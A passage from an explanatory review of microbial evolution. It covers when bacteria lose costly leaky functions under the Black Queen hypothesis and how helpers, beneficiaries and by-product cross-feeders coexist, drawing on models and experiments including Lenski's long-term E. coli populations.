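To estimate how much leakage would be enough, Ramesh and colleagues adapted a model that van Vliet, Hauert and colleagues (2022) had developed in *Global dynamics of microbial communities emerge from local interaction rules*. It describes an auxotroph whose neighbours all make the amino acid it lacks. The auxotroph's growth follows Monod's equation, as in the chemostat, except that the concentration that counts is the one inside the cell:

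μ = μmax × I/(K + I)

Here I is the internal concentration of the amino acid and K is the concentration at which the cell grows at half its top rate. As a cell grows, it also has to fill its new volume to the same concentration. It must therefore take in the amino acid at a rate of μ × I, if one ignores the little that leaks back out. Let x be growth as a fraction of the top rate, μ/μmax, and let q be the rate of intake divided by μmax × K. Combining the two conditions gives:

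q = x²/(1 − x)

The supply q rises in proportion to how much amino acid the neighbours leak and to how well the auxotroph takes it up compared with them.

The auxotrophs grew at 0.23 per hour out of a possible 0.90, so x was about 0.26 and q about 0.09. To grow as fast as the wild type, they would have to reach 0.70, making x about 0.78 and q about 2.7. Growing three times as fast therefore takes 30 times the supply, because the cell has to fill three times as much new volume per hour and needs about ten times the internal concentration. Ramesh and colleagues' fuller calculation, based on how fast an auxotroph would grow with only wild-type neighbours, put the shortfall at a factor of about 25. They regard their leakage rates as order-of-magnitude estimates. A larger advantage from losing the gene would lower the threshold.

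A similar shortfall appeared with nitrogen fixation, which had seemed a good candidate for Black Queen evolution because it takes so much energy. In *Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant*, Schakel and colleagues mixed the nitrogen-fixing bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* with a mutant of itself that could not fix nitrogen. They added a second species, *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*, engineered to excrete ammonium, which the mutant could use instead. The mutant still lost to its ancestor because ammonium was too scarce. In the team's model, the mutant could have kept up with the ancestor only if its maximum growth rate had been eight times as high, but a realistic figure was about 1.1 times. For a mutant with a smaller advantage to keep up, *R. palustris* would have had to excrete ten to a hundred times as much ammonium.

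These results make it puzzling that auxotrophs appeared at all in D'Souza and Kost's unsupplied flasks. The reason may be that the flasks ran out of food every day. Starved cells can release more amino acids than growing ones, and dying cells spill their contents. In a flask, whatever they release stays there until the next transfer. In Ramesh and colleagues' chambers, the cells grew steadily and flowing medium carried leaked amino acids away. Adaptation between the partners seems a less likely explanation, because auxotrophs from the unsupplied populations grew as well beside the ancestor as beside prototrophs from their own population. Auxotrophs from the supplied populations did grow better beside their own prototrophs, so in those populations either the prototrophs had come to release more or the auxotrophs had become better at exploiting them.

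The chambers may therefore understate what neighbours can supply in nature. Viruses are thought to kill 20 to 40 per cent of marine bacteria every day, and each burst cell releases amino acids that an auxotroph could use. This source differs from the steady leak of a healthy helper, and an auxotroph that lives on it depends more on the death of nearby cells than on any particular living neighbour.

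### Switching a gene off instead of losing it

An ample supply of a nutrient doesn't guarantee that losing the ability to make it is beneficial. Chuang, Behringer and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal cross-feeding between bacteria can limit the emergence of metabolic dependencies*, grew *E. coli* together with *R. palustris*, which gets its energy from light. *E. coli* ferments glucose into organic acids, which *R. palustris* uses as its carbon source. *R. palustris*, again engineered to excrete ammonium, provides *E. coli* with nitrogen and also releases adenine, one of the purines that cells need for DNA and RNA. Making purines takes a lot of energy and materials, so the team expected *E. coli* to lose the ability to make them.

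The team grew ten cocultures of the two species and ten monocultures of each. They transferred a sample of every culture to fresh medium once a week for 650 to 803 generations, or two and a half to three years at about five generations a week.

The expected dependence did not appear. Chuang and colleagues tested 40 *E. coli* isolates from the cocultures, and none needed adenine. Sequencing also revealed no mutations in the genes for purine synthesis. Four of the 40 isolates from *E. coli* monocultures seemed to need adenine, although they had no *R. palustris* to provide it. The team has no explanation for this.

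Forty isolates is a small sample. If auxotrophs had made up 2 per cent of the *E. coli* in every coculture, a random sample of 40 would have contained none about 45 per cent of the time. D'Souza and Kost, who found auxotrophs at such frequencies, screened 1,000 colonies from each population. Sequencing the purine genes doesn't fully rule out auxotrophs either, since regulatory mutations elsewhere can also cause auxotrophy.

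Better evidence comes from a direct test in which Chuang and colleagues deleted *purH*, a gene that *E. coli* needs to make purines. The mutant could not grow without adenine. With adenine, it grew no faster than its parent, and its share of the population did not rise when the two were grown together. So even if the screen missed a few adenine auxotrophs, they probably gained no advantage from losing the function.

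This is probably because *E. coli* had already reduced its expression of the gene. In coculture, the level of *purH* transcripts (the RNA copies from which a cell makes the protein) was 20 per cent of the level in monoculture. Adding adenine to a monoculture lowered it to 12 per cent. Most of the resources a cell uses on a gene go into expressing it rather than into maintaining its DNA. A cell that stops expressing a gene therefore saves most of these resources and can still turn the gene back on if the supply fails.

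Regulation changes the comparison between the benefit of losing a function, B, and the harm, C. Suppose a function uses 1 per cent of a cell's resources at full expression. If the cell lowers expression to 20 per cent, and resource use falls in proportion, losing the gene saves only another 0.2 per cent, but an inadequate supply does as much harm as before. A mutant that would die without the function would then need its neighbours to meet more than 99.8 per cent of its requirement, compared with 99 per cent if its ancestor could not regulate the gene. Transcripts are only a rough guide to resource use, so the real numbers could be quite different.

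Iron followed the same pattern. *R. palustris* releases siderophores, molecules that bind scarce iron so that cells can absorb it. In monoculture, mutants with damaged siderophore genes became common, probably by using siderophores from other cells. They did not become common in coculture, where expression of a siderophore gene was 20 per cent of the monoculture level, apparently because *E. coli* somehow made iron easier to get. So the presence of *E. coli* seems to have protected the gene from loss, roughly the reverse of what one would expect from the Black Queen hypothesis alone.

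Ramesh and colleagues' growth rates fit this account too. Adding an amino acid raised the wild type's growth rate from 0.70 to 0.84 per hour, while the auxotrophs reached 0.90. A cell could therefore gain 0.14 of the total 0.20 improvement while keeping its genes, and only the remaining 0.06 required losing one. Regulation may not explain all of the 0.14, but *E. coli* does reduce its synthesis of an amino acid when that amino acid is plentiful.

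It is less clear why the last 0.06 remains. Ramesh and colleagues think that wild-type cells keep expressing the pathway at a low level, and that the auxotrophs benefit from not doing so. But the *purH* mutant gained no detectable advantage from avoiding similar low-level expression of the purine pathway. Perhaps *E. coli* shuts down some pathways more completely than others. D'Souza and Kost leave open whether amino acid auxotrophs benefit from making fewer enzymes or from a change in how material flows through their metabolism.

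Genes can also disappear for reasons other than saving resources. In earlier cocultures with a different laboratory strain of *E. coli*, mutations in the purine genes did appear, at low frequency. Adenine is toxic to that strain, and Chuang and colleagues found that deleting *purH* removed the toxicity. The mutants probably spread because they tolerated adenine better. Someone who looked only at the genomes could easily have mistaken this for Black Queen evolution.

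### When loss is favoured

Together, the experiments suggest that selection favours losing a function when the outside supply is ample, when keeping the function still reduces fitness despite regulation, and when the cell is good at taking up the substance it would no longer make.

Whether neighbours can provide an ample supply depends partly on where they perform the function. Amino acids and ammonium form inside the cell, which uses most of them before they can escape. Schakel and colleagues simulated hypothetical bacteria that produced ammonium outside their cells, so that every cell had equal access to it. The mutant that could not fix nitrogen then gained on its ancestor from every starting frequency, as long as losing the function gave it some growth advantage. This may be why peroxide removal, which unavoidably benefits neighbouring cells, is a more convincing example of Black Queen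 evolution than nitrogen fixation.

Uptake is the least studied of the three conditions. *R. palustris* was surrounded by the adenine it released and continued to express its own *purH* gene in monoculture, yet no adenine auxotrophs appeared among its isolates. Chuang and colleagues suspect that it cannot take adenine back in well, which would also explain why adenine builds up around it. *E. coli* seems to have become better at using its partner's adenine without coming to need it. In the cocultures it evolved up to 40 copies of a stretch of DNA that includes a gene for an adenine transporter, and several isolates grew better when they had adenine. Extra expression of the transporter alone did not help, so the benefit of the copies is uncertain.

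A mutant can also persist where these conditions fail, if it is spatially separated from its ancestor. Schakel and colleagues placed the *V. natriegens* mutant and the ammonium producer on one side of a vial of soft gel and the ancestor on the other. The mutant now persisted, and in simulations it did so even when losing the gene gave it no advantage, because it used up the sugar around it before the ancestor could spread there. Stirring the gel beforehand let the populations overlap more and largely removed this protection.

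*Plasticity and epistasis strongly affect bacterial fitness after losing multiple metabolic genes* (2015) reports competitions between wild-type *E. coli* and mutants unable to make one, two or three amino acids. The fitness gain from losing these functions depended on which sugar or other carbon source the cells were growing on and which other functions they had already lost, and it tended to level off as losses accumulated. This counts against the suggestion that beneficiaries lose functions at an increasing rate because each saving is a larger share of a shrinking total. That effect may exist, but in these mutants diminishing returns outweighed it.

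## How helpers and beneficiaries coexist on one resource

A mutant that grows faster because it has lost a function will spread at its ancestor's expense. Both live on the same limiting resource, so by the logic of Hardin's savings bank, the mutant should replace its ancestor completely. But if the ancestor is the mutant's only source of the lost function, the mutant's advantage shrinks as it spreads, because fewer helpers remain. Morris and colleagues predicted in 2012 that the mutant would stop spreading once the remaining helpers provided just enough for both types to grow at the same rate.

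### Where the advantage reverses

In a hypothetical example, a mutant needs 10 per cent less of the limiting nutrient per cell than its ancestor, so the benefit B is 0.1. The nutrient needed for one ancestral cell is therefore enough for 1/0.9, or about 1.11, mutant cells. If growth rises in proportion, the mutant grows 11 per cent faster than the ancestor when it has all the help it needs, but it cannot grow without help. A population of only helpers would supply 4.5 times as much help as the mutant needs. If the total number of cells stays the same and the culture is well mixed, the supply falls in proportion to the helpers' share of the population.

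| Helpers (% of cells) | Help available (% of need) | Mutant's growth relative to helper's |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 225 | 1.11 |
| 22.2 | 100 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 67.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.50 |

The mutant keeps its full advantage until helpers fall to about 22 per cent of the population, then loses it all by 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, it gets only 90 per cent of the help it needs, and the shortfall exactly cancels its advantage. If helpers become rarer than that, they outgrow the mutant and their share recovers, so the population settles at 20 per cent helpers whether it starts with more or fewer.

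The general formula comes from setting the benefit of the loss equal to its cost. Let H be the help that a population of helpers alone would supply, as a multiple of what the mutant needs, and let p be the helpers' share. When help is short, the cost C is 1 − H × p. Setting this equal to B gives:

p = (1 − B)/H

The size of the saving hardly affects the balance. If B were 0.002, as estimated for catalase in *Prochlorococcus*, helpers would settle at 22.2 per cent instead of 20. The amount each helper supplies matters much more, and doubling it would halve the helpers' share.

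The mutant can invade only if H is greater than 1 − B. If helpers supply only 80 per cent of the need, even the first mutant, surrounded only by helpers, grows at 0.8 × 1.11, or about 0.89, times their rate, and its descendants die out. The amino acid auxotrophs that lived on their neighbours' leakage in single-cell experiments were in this position.

In the standard equations for competitive exclusion, two species can share a resource only if their break-even levels happen to be equal. The helper and the mutant don't need this coincidence, because changes in their numbers bring the levels together. The mutant breaks even at a lower resource level than the helper when help is plentiful and at a higher one when help is scarce. Morris and colleagues cite a 1986 chemostat model by Lenski and Hattingh in which two competitors coexist on one resource when one inhibitor, such as an antibiotic,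 is present. One could keep the exclusion principle by counting the inhibitor as a second limiting factor, but the two types still compete for a single food in a uniform environment.

This balance protects the helper better than it protects the beneficiary. If a mutation doubled the beneficiary's growth rate at every level of help, helpers in the example would fall to 10 per cent of the population but no further, because the beneficiaries would then be getting only 45 per cent of the help they need. But a mutation that raised the helper's growth rate by more than 11 per cent would eliminate the beneficiary, since the helper would then grow faster even when help was ample. A small population could still lose its last helpers by chance, and the beneficiaries would die out after them.

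### Peroxide and a plasmid

In *Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function*, Morris, Papoulis and Lenski (2014) tested whether such a balance would last while both types continued to evolve. They added a plasmid, an accessory piece of DNA, to an *E. coli* strain that was sensitive to hydrogen peroxide. The plasmid carried the gene for KatG, an enzyme that destroys peroxide. Cells sometimes divide without passing the plasmid to both daughters. A daughter without it saves the resources needed to make KatG but must rely on other cells to remove peroxide.

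In populations without peroxide, the plasmid-free cells outcompeted the carriers, which shows how much making the enzyme slowed growth. In three populations with peroxide, the two types coexisted for at least 1,200 generations. Morris describes about 150 daily transfers to fresh medium, with roughly eight generations a day, under strong light that generated the peroxide. Plasmid-free cells could barely survive alone under that light.

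Sequenced helpers from all three populations had mutations in the same two genes, while the beneficiaries had mutations in two different genes. The plasmid-free beneficiaries must therefore have persisted long enough to adapt in their own way. This counts against the explanation that they were always present only because carriers kept producing them by accident, with each dying without lasting descendants. Morris regards the two types as separate ecotypes, roughly the bacterial equivalent of species, because different mutations were advantageous in each.

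The proportions of the two types fluctuated as beneficial mutations arose in either type, but neither eliminated the other. The plasmid-free cells continued to depend on the carriers for protection against peroxide. If they had evolved their own defence, nothing would have stopped them from displacing the carriers.

The evolved carriers removed peroxide faster than their ancestor had, and the plasmid slowed their growth less. A cell that removes peroxide presumably protects itself first, so removing it faster can be an advantage even though neighbours benefit too. According to the formula for p, however, a more effective helper raises H and so lowers the share of helpers that the population needs, which means much of the improvement would go to the beneficiaries.

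The experiment used a favourable case. The starting strain was highly sensitive to peroxide, and expressing KatG from the plasmid was a heavy burden, so the mutant benefited greatly from not expressing it but also strongly needed help. How often these conditions occur in nature is much less clear.

### Leaking enough, but not everything

The worked example assumes that a helper always has enough of the function for itself. If all the benefit escaped, a shortage would harm helpers and beneficiaries equally, but only helpers would spend resources on the function. Beneficiaries would then keep their advantage until the function disappeared.

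In *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, Zomorrodi and Segrè (2017) calculated where coexistence gives way to collapse. One of their cases is yeast growing on sucrose, which it splits into glucose and fructose with invertase, an enzyme on the cell surface. Some of the glucose and fructose diffuses away, and mutants that make no invertase can live on it. Zomorrodi and Segrè used a model of the yeast's whole metabolism to estimate how fast each type would grow, then treated the growth rates as payoffs in a game.

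Producers took over when the enzyme took little energy to make and they captured a lot of the sugar. When the enzyme took too much energy or producers captured too little sugar, non-producers took over and the community collapsed. Between these extremes, the two coexisted at a final ratio that did not depend on their starting ratio. Earlier experiments with real yeast had found all three outcomes.

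The same method gave a similar result for *E. coli* that leaked amino acids. Each of the 20 amino acids had a level of leakage above which non-producers took over and the community collapsed. The model's estimates of the mutants' relative fitness fell within the measured range when mutants were in the minority, but were too low when they were in the majority.

For helpers and beneficiaries to coexist, leakage has to be high enough for a rare beneficiary to gain but low enough for a rare helper to recover. Peroxide removal seems to meet both requirements. Neighbours unavoidably benefit, but the enzyme works inside the cell, which gives its maker some extra protection.

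### When other species supply the function

The balance between a mutant and its ancestor depends on the ancestor being the only helper. As Morris and colleagues recognised in 2012, enough help from unrelated species would let the mutant eliminate its ancestor. Extending the formula shows how much is enough. Let U be the help that comes from unrelated species, as a fraction of what the mutant needs. The ancestor now has to make up only the remainder:

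p = (1 − B − U)/H

In the worked example, outside help equal to 45 per cent of the need reduces the ancestor's share from 20 to 10 per cent, and help equal to 90 per cent reduces it to zero. The mutant then grows at least as fast as the ancestor even when no ancestors are left, and any further outside help makes it the better competitor.

Outside help can also allow the mutant to invade. If helpers alone supply only 80 per cent of the need, the mutant fails. If outside help worth 30 per cent is added, the mutant can spread until the ancestor makes up 75 per cent of the population. A moderate supply from other species can therefore create a new dependence and leave the ancestor in place, while a larger supply eliminates the ancestor.

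The yeast that split sucrose fit this pattern. When experimenters added glucose to the medium, the equilibrium share of invertase producers fell, and with enough glucose the producers died out. Zomorrodi and Segrè's calculations reproduced this result. The glucose came from the experimenters rather than another species, but the non-producers likewise no longer needed the producers.

The review *Less Is More: Genome Reduction and the Emergence of Cooperation* (2019) considers it very likely that unrelated organisms can provide such support in real mixed communities. If so, the stable pair of mutant and ancestor may be mostly a laboratory phenomenon. In *Prochlorococcus*, which lacks catalase in every known branch, the beneficiaries seem to have replaced the helpers completely. Calfee and colleagues suggest that rival phytoplankton contributed to its success by removing peroxide, although they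 think it impossible to establish whether those rivals helped cause the original loss of the gene.

Dependence then preserves the function rather than any particular lineage. Selection for saving resources cannot by itself eliminate peroxide removal from the community, because losing the function becomes harmful once it is scarce enough. This protects whichever species still remove peroxide, which may not include the beneficiary's own ancestor. Morris and colleagues compare the few remaining helpers to keystone species, whose importance to a community far exceeds their numbers. A helper has this protection only while no other species can take over its role.

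### Which species remains the helper

In 2012, Morris and colleagues suggested that helpers might be the unlucky species that were slowest to lose the function. Adkins-Jablonsky, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Market forces determine the distribution of a leaky function*, found a more predictable cause. They built a community from two *E. coli* strains that differed only by a mutation that made each live on a food the other could not use. The strains stood in for two species that do not compete for food. The leaky function was antibiotic resistance, since resistant cells also protected sensitive cells by removing the antibiotic from the environment.

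The starting communities contained only resistant cells, but sensitive cells of both species quickly invaded. Resistant and sensitive cells then coexisted for 500 generations. In 15 of 18 replicates, however, one species, always the same one, lost resistance entirely, leaving the other as the only helper. If each species had been equally likely to lose resistance, the chance of the same species losing it in all 15 would have been about 1 in 16,000.

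Without the antibiotic, the resistance gene slowed the growth of both species equally, so neither stood to gain more growth by losing it. The species that tolerated the antibiotic less well without the gene gained more from keeping it and became the helper. Which species became the helper did not depend on how efficiently each removed the antibiotic.

A hypothetical example shows why even a small difference in tolerance can lead to a complete division of labour. Suppose resistance slows the growth of both species by 5 per cent. As sensitive cells spread, the community removes less antibiotic, and the concentration rises until it slows sensitive cells of the delicate species by 5 per cent, which cancels their advantage over resistant cells of that species. The same concentration slows sensitive cells of the hardier species by only 2 per cent, so they still outgrow their resistant relatives.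 The concentration cannot rise further, because resistant cells of the delicate species would then spread and remove more of the antibiotic. It stays at a level where the hardier species always grows faster without resistance, so its resistant cells eventually disappear.

Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues compare this to comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up least. The delicate species gives up less by being resistant, because it would do badly as a beneficiary. Their model suggests that in communities with several leaky functions, the same process could divide the functions fairly evenly between species. This conflicts with the "shooting the moon" idea that existing helpers tend to accumulate more functions. Neither prediction has much direct support yet, because the experiment involved only one function and two nearly identical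 strains.

The experiment also provides evidence that outside help leads to the ancestor's exclusion. In those 15 replicates, resistant cells of the hardier species died out while a species that ate a different food kept the antibiotic level down. In the other three, neither species had lost resistance completely after 500 generations. Those three may have needed more time, or differed in some way that allowed both species to remain helpers.

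### Coexistence through separation

A mutant and its ancestor can coexist even with help from another species if they are partly separated in space. Schakel and colleagues grew a *V. natriegens* mutant with the ammonium producer *R. palustris*. The mutant lost to its ancestor in well-mixed cultures, but persisted when mutant and ancestor started on opposite sides of a vial of soft gel.

Schakel and colleagues tested for coexistence by starting cultures with many ratios of mutant to ancestor. After six days they measured whether the mutant's share of the *V. natriegens* cells had risen or fallen. If a type gains when it is rare and loses when it is common, the other type cannot easily eliminate it. The two types are predicted to settle at the ratio where neither gains.

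When *R. palustris* and the mutant started on one side and the ancestor on the other, the predicted balance was 77 per cent mutants (uncertainty range 64 to 98 per cent). The team's simulation had also predicted coexistence, but with 38 per cent mutants. When *R. palustris* started beside the ancestor and the mutant was alone, the predicted balance fell to 7 per cent mutants. Being close to the supplier therefore greatly increased the mutant's share, but the mutant could persist farther away if it was separated from its ancestor and some ammonium still reached it. When the cells settled at random through the gel, the mutant was on course for extinction even in an unstirred culture.

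In the simulations, the mutant's highest growth rate anywhere in the gel never exceeded the ancestor's, but its average growth rate across all its cells was higher for most of the run. Schakel and colleagues call the mutant neither a beneficiary nor a cheater, because both terms imply an advantage from losing the gene.

The team inferred long-term coexistence from single six-day cultures, without following the populations for many generations. In nature, the separation would have to last or recur. Flowing water or cells that swim away could achieve this, but Schakel and colleagues think it improbable that every gene loss in a long series would coincide with both separation from the ancestor and access to a supplier. They expect that mutations that do improve growth, as in the Black Queen hypothesis, are also needed to explain lineages that have lost many functions.

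The mutant's dependence did not protect its ancestor in these cultures, because the ammonium came from *R. palustris*. The mutant was the one that needed protection, and it got this from its distance from the ancestor.

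## By-products as new resources

Two types can also coexist because one eats what the other excretes. If one bacterium turns part of its glucose into acetate and another grows on the acetate, a culture supplied only with glucose contains two foods. The second bacterium only has to use acetate better than the first does. Unlike the beneficiaries of shared detoxification, it doesn't need to have lost any function.

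### A model with leakage

Marsland, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Available energy fluxes drive a transition*, added leaked by-products to the standard equations for competing consumers. In simplified notation, for each species i and each resource j:

dNᵢ/dt = gᵢ × Nᵢ × [Σⱼ (1 − l) × cᵢⱼ × Rⱼ − mᵢ]

dRⱼ/dt = sⱼ − D × Rⱼ − Σᵢ Nᵢ × cᵢⱼ × Rⱼ + Σᵢ Σₖ Nᵢ × l × Pⱼₖ × cᵢₖ × Rₖ

In the first equation, Nᵢ is the number of cells of species i, and Rⱼ is the amount of resource j, measured by its energy content. A cell takes up that resource at the rate cᵢⱼ × Rⱼ, leaks a fraction l of the energy as by-products and keeps the rest. Each cell needs mᵢ for the population to hold steady, and gᵢ converts any surplus into growth.

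The second equation describes how the amount of each resource changes. The outside supply adds sⱼ, the outflow removes a fraction D per hour, cells take some up, and the last term adds what they leak. Pⱼₖ is the share of the energy leaked from resource k that comes out as resource j. If half the energy leaked from glucose comes out as acetate, Pⱼₖ is 0.5 for that pair. In a culture fed only on glucose, s is zero for every other resource.

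Suppose every consumer leaks 30 per cent of the energy it takes up, and a tenth of each by-product washes out before anything eats it. From one unit of glucose, the first consumer keeps 0.7 and releases 0.3 as acetate. The acetate eater takes up 0.27, keeps 0.189 and releases 0.081 as another by-product. A third species could take up only 0.073 of the original unit and would keep 0.051, about a fourteenth of what the first consumer kept.

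Greater leakage spreads the energy more evenly but wastes more of it. At 80 per cent leakage, the three consumers keep 0.2, 0.144 and about 0.104 of the original unit. An endless chain of consumers would keep 0.71 in total, compared with 0.96 at 30 per cent leakage. San Roman and Wagner (2018), in *An enormous potential for niche construction through bacterial cross-feeding*, found the same trend when they simulated a chemostat with a detailed model of *E. coli* metabolism. An acetate producer and an acetate consumer coexisted, but their combined biomass fell as the producer excreted more.

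A by-product also has to become plentiful enough for its consumer to break even. If cells release it at a rate p and none take it up, it builds up to p/D, where outflow removes it as fast as cells release it. A specialist on it can invade only if p/D exceeds the specialist's break-even level, m/((1 − l) × c). Small supplies and small leaks therefore support few species.

Marsland and colleagues simulated communities drawn from 200 species, with 100 possible resources, only one of which was supplied from outside. When the supply or the leakage was low, few species survived, and many of the survivors got most of their energy from the supplied resource. When both were high, many more survived, and most of them couldn't eat the supplied resource. The number of surviving species was always well below the number of resources.

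### One clone becomes three

*Ex Uno Plures* (Kinnersley, Wenger and colleagues, 2014) describes an *E. coli* population that grew from a single clone in a chemostat supplied only with glucose. Within 765 generations it contained a glucose specialist that excretes acetate and glycerol (or a close chemical relative of glycerol), a second strain that scavenges the acetate, and a third that scavenges the glycerol. The three strains coexisted when researchers put them back together, although a chemostat that receives only glucose should end up with just the strain that can live on the least of it. They made up about 65, 10 and 2.5 per cent of the population. These published figures are approximate and leave more than a fifth of the cells unaccounted for.

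Yang, Alexander and colleagues (2020), in *Fitness and Productivity Increase with Ecotypic Diversity among Escherichia coli Strains*, rebuilt the community with fluorescent labels. They found about nine glucose specialists to every acetate user and about five to every glycerol user. This makes the glycerol user the more common of the two minorities, the reverse of the earlier figures, perhaps because these ratios come from cultures of two strains rather than three. They also measured how much food each culture left in the vessel at steady state, in micromoles per litre:

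| Culture | Glucose left | Acetate left |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1.33 | 54 |
| Glucose specialist | 0.09 | 37 |
| Acetate user | 0.20 | 0 |
| Glycerol user | 0.23 | 52 |
| All three evolved strains | 0.18 | 0 |

The glucose specialist leaves the least glucose, so it should exclude the other two when glucose is the only food. The three evolved strains differ only slightly in how much glucose they leave, though, and only one of Yang and colleagues' two statistical tests detected the difference. The acetate user leaves no measurable acetate, so it wins the competition for acetate by the same rule. The ancestor was not the best competitor for anything, and any of the evolved strains could displace it within ten generations. Competitive exclusion therefore still occurred in these vessels, and the survivors were the strains that had a resource of their own.

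The three strains together produced almost twice the biomass of the ancestor. This need not conflict with San Roman and Wagner's simulation, in which leakage lowered the total, because the simulation compares a leaky producer with an ideal one that wastes nothing. Real strains leak anyway, and a scavenger recovers some of the loss.

However, the amount of acetate recovered seems too small to explain a near doubling. The acetate that the glucose specialist leaves behind when it grows alone contains less than 2 per cent of the carbon in the glucose it receives. Acetate also inhibits growth, so the scavenger may help mostly by removing it. The specialist may excrete more acetate when a partner keeps the concentration low.

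Such splits are common in the laboratory. In *Acetate and glycerol are not uniquely suited for the evolution of cross-feeding*, San Roman and Wagner (2020) report that lasting coexistence evolved in 11 of 15 chemostat experiments of this kind. Acetate cross-feeding also maintained it in five of the others that researchers analysed, they report. In the population that Kinnersley and colleagues sequenced, the glucose specialist shares only one single-letter mutation with the other strains, so the lineages must have separated early, and neither scavenger descends from the specialist that feeds it.

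### Why one strain does not eat both foods

The L and S types of Lenski's long-term experiment also depend on acetate. Großkopf, Consuegra and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic modelling in a dynamic evolutionary framework predicts adaptive diversification of bacteria*, followed each type through a day's growth, using ten times the usual amount of glucose to make the measurements more accurate. L used up the glucose in five hours and S in six, and both had excreted acetate by then. S had eaten all of its acetate by the ninth hour, when L had barely started to eat its own. The two lineages have coexisted since about generation 6,500, which was more than 50,000 generations by the time of the paper.

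Each type recovers when it becomes rare. When L is common, it produces a lot of acetate, which favours S. When S is common, the few L cells can outgrow it on glucose. But this balance would fail if L evolved to use acetate as well as S does. L would then gain on S during the glucose phase, lose nothing afterwards, and increase its share every day until S was gone.

Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, argue that two constraints on metabolism prevent this:

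- Fast growth on glucose requires a cell to excrete acetate. Fermentation takes less protein than respiration to produce the same energy, so a fast-growing cell ferments some of its glucose and releases acetate as waste.
- Fast growth also delays the switch to acetate, because the cell has to run part of its central metabolism in the opposite direction, and some of those reactions are hard to reverse.

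A strain that escaped the first constraint would leave S without food, and one that escaped the second would eat the acetate itself. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (2023) reports that neither kind of strain has taken over in the long-term experiment. This is good evidence that escape is difficult for *E. coli* in this medium, but it doesn't show that escape is impossible or that other by-products come with similar constraints.

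Removing one partner gives further evidence. *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* (2023) reports that S could split again when grown without L, producing a new type that resembled L in some ways. According to Huang and colleagues, this took about 60 generations, and the new type was outcompeted when L was also present. L seems to occupy a niche that another strain will fill if L is missing, although the new type also behaved in ways that neither L nor S does.

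*Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (2023) reports that 9 of the experiment's 12 populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. The mechanism of coexistence is still unknown in most of them.

The daily alternation of plenty and starvation probably helps the types coexist. *Beware batch culture* (2017) describes simulated organisms that evolved in a similar cycle until one type fed on another's by-products. When the researchers moved well-established communities of these organisms to constant conditions, coexistence failed in half of the trials. The by-product eater died out in 80 per cent of the failures. The chemostat strains show that by-products can support coexistence under constant conditions too, but types that coexist in daily-transfer cultures may not do so when conditions are constant.

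### The citrate eaters

After more than 30,000 generations, a lineage in another of Lenski's populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The medium had always contained about 327 milligrams of citrate per litre, to help the cells absorb iron, and 25 milligrams of glucose. The population grew several-fold after the change, and a lineage that could not use citrate survived alongside the new one for more than 10,000 generations.

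Turner, Blount and colleagues showed in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023) that the citrate users fed the non-users. The protein that brings citrate into the cell has to export another molecule in exchange, usually succinate, fumarate or malate. All three accumulated in the medium while the cells were consuming citrate, then disappeared within hours.

Non-users from generation 33,000 or earlier couldn't grow measurably on these compounds, while every non-user tested from generation 34,000 onwards could. The change came mainly from a mutation that repaired a broken sensor gene. When Turner and colleagues put the repaired gene into the experiment's original ancestor, the ancestor grew on all three compounds too.

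The new food made the non-users partly dependent on their neighbours. Turner and colleagues competed a non-user from generation 34,000 against one from generation 33,000. The later strain grew 14 per cent faster than the earlier one when citrate users were present, but 6 per cent slower without them because the repaired gene slows growth on glucose.

A flask that had one limiting resource now had at least five: glucose, citrate, and the by-products succinate, fumarate and malate. The non-users could also start growing on glucose sooner each day than the citrate users, so cross-feeding was probably not the only reason they survived.

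### Replaying an extinction

The non-users died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. The citrate users may have evolved to exclude them, either by leaking less or by competing better for the same foods. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, tested this explanation by replaying evolution from frozen samples of the population. Beneficial mutations in this experiment take hundreds of generations to spread, so if one caused the extinction, it should already have been present at generation 43,500, and the extinction should happen again in the replays.

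They started 20 populations from the sample taken at generation 43,500 and 20 from the sample taken at generation 40,000, and let each evolve for 500 generations. The non-users survived in all 40, and also in a single population that started from generation 43,000 and evolved for 2,500 generations.

The non-users survived in all 20 late replays, which rules out near-certain extinction but not a moderate risk. If they had a 14 per cent chance of dying out in each replay, they would still have survived in all 20 about 5 per cent of the time.

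In a second, more persuasive test, Turner and colleagues added non-users from generation 43,000 to citrate users from before and after the extinction. In cultures of a single citrate-using clone, non-users that started at about 3,000 cells per millilitre rose to about 4 million within a week, and those that started at 30 million fell to the same level. Non-users could also invade samples of the whole population from after the extinction, which they could hardly have done if the citrate users had evolved to exclude them.

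Chance loss during the daily transfers doesn't explain the extinction either. Each day the experimenters move a hundredth of the culture to a fresh flask. Before the extinction the culture held more than ten million non-users, so the chance of leaving all of them behind was less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰. After eliminating other explanations, Turner and colleagues conclude that a rare accident killed the non-users, perhaps soap residue in a flask or a problem with the water. They have no direct evidence of such an accident.

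The extinction shows a limit to this kind of coexistence. A type that grows faster when it is rare can recover from a large loss, but only if some of its cells survive. The non-users were the smaller population, which made them more vulnerable to an accident that the citrate users survived. After the non-users had gone, some of the citrate users started to exploit the same resources, so non-users reintroduced into a population sample from generation 50,000 reached less than a tenth of their previous density.

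### The limit on the number of species

By-products can increase the number of species a culture supports, but at a steady state that number is still limited by the number of resources, including by-products. Each surviving species' growth must balance its losses, which gives one equation per species, with the resource levels as unknowns. If there are more species than resources, there are more equations than unknowns, and they have a common solution only by coincidence.

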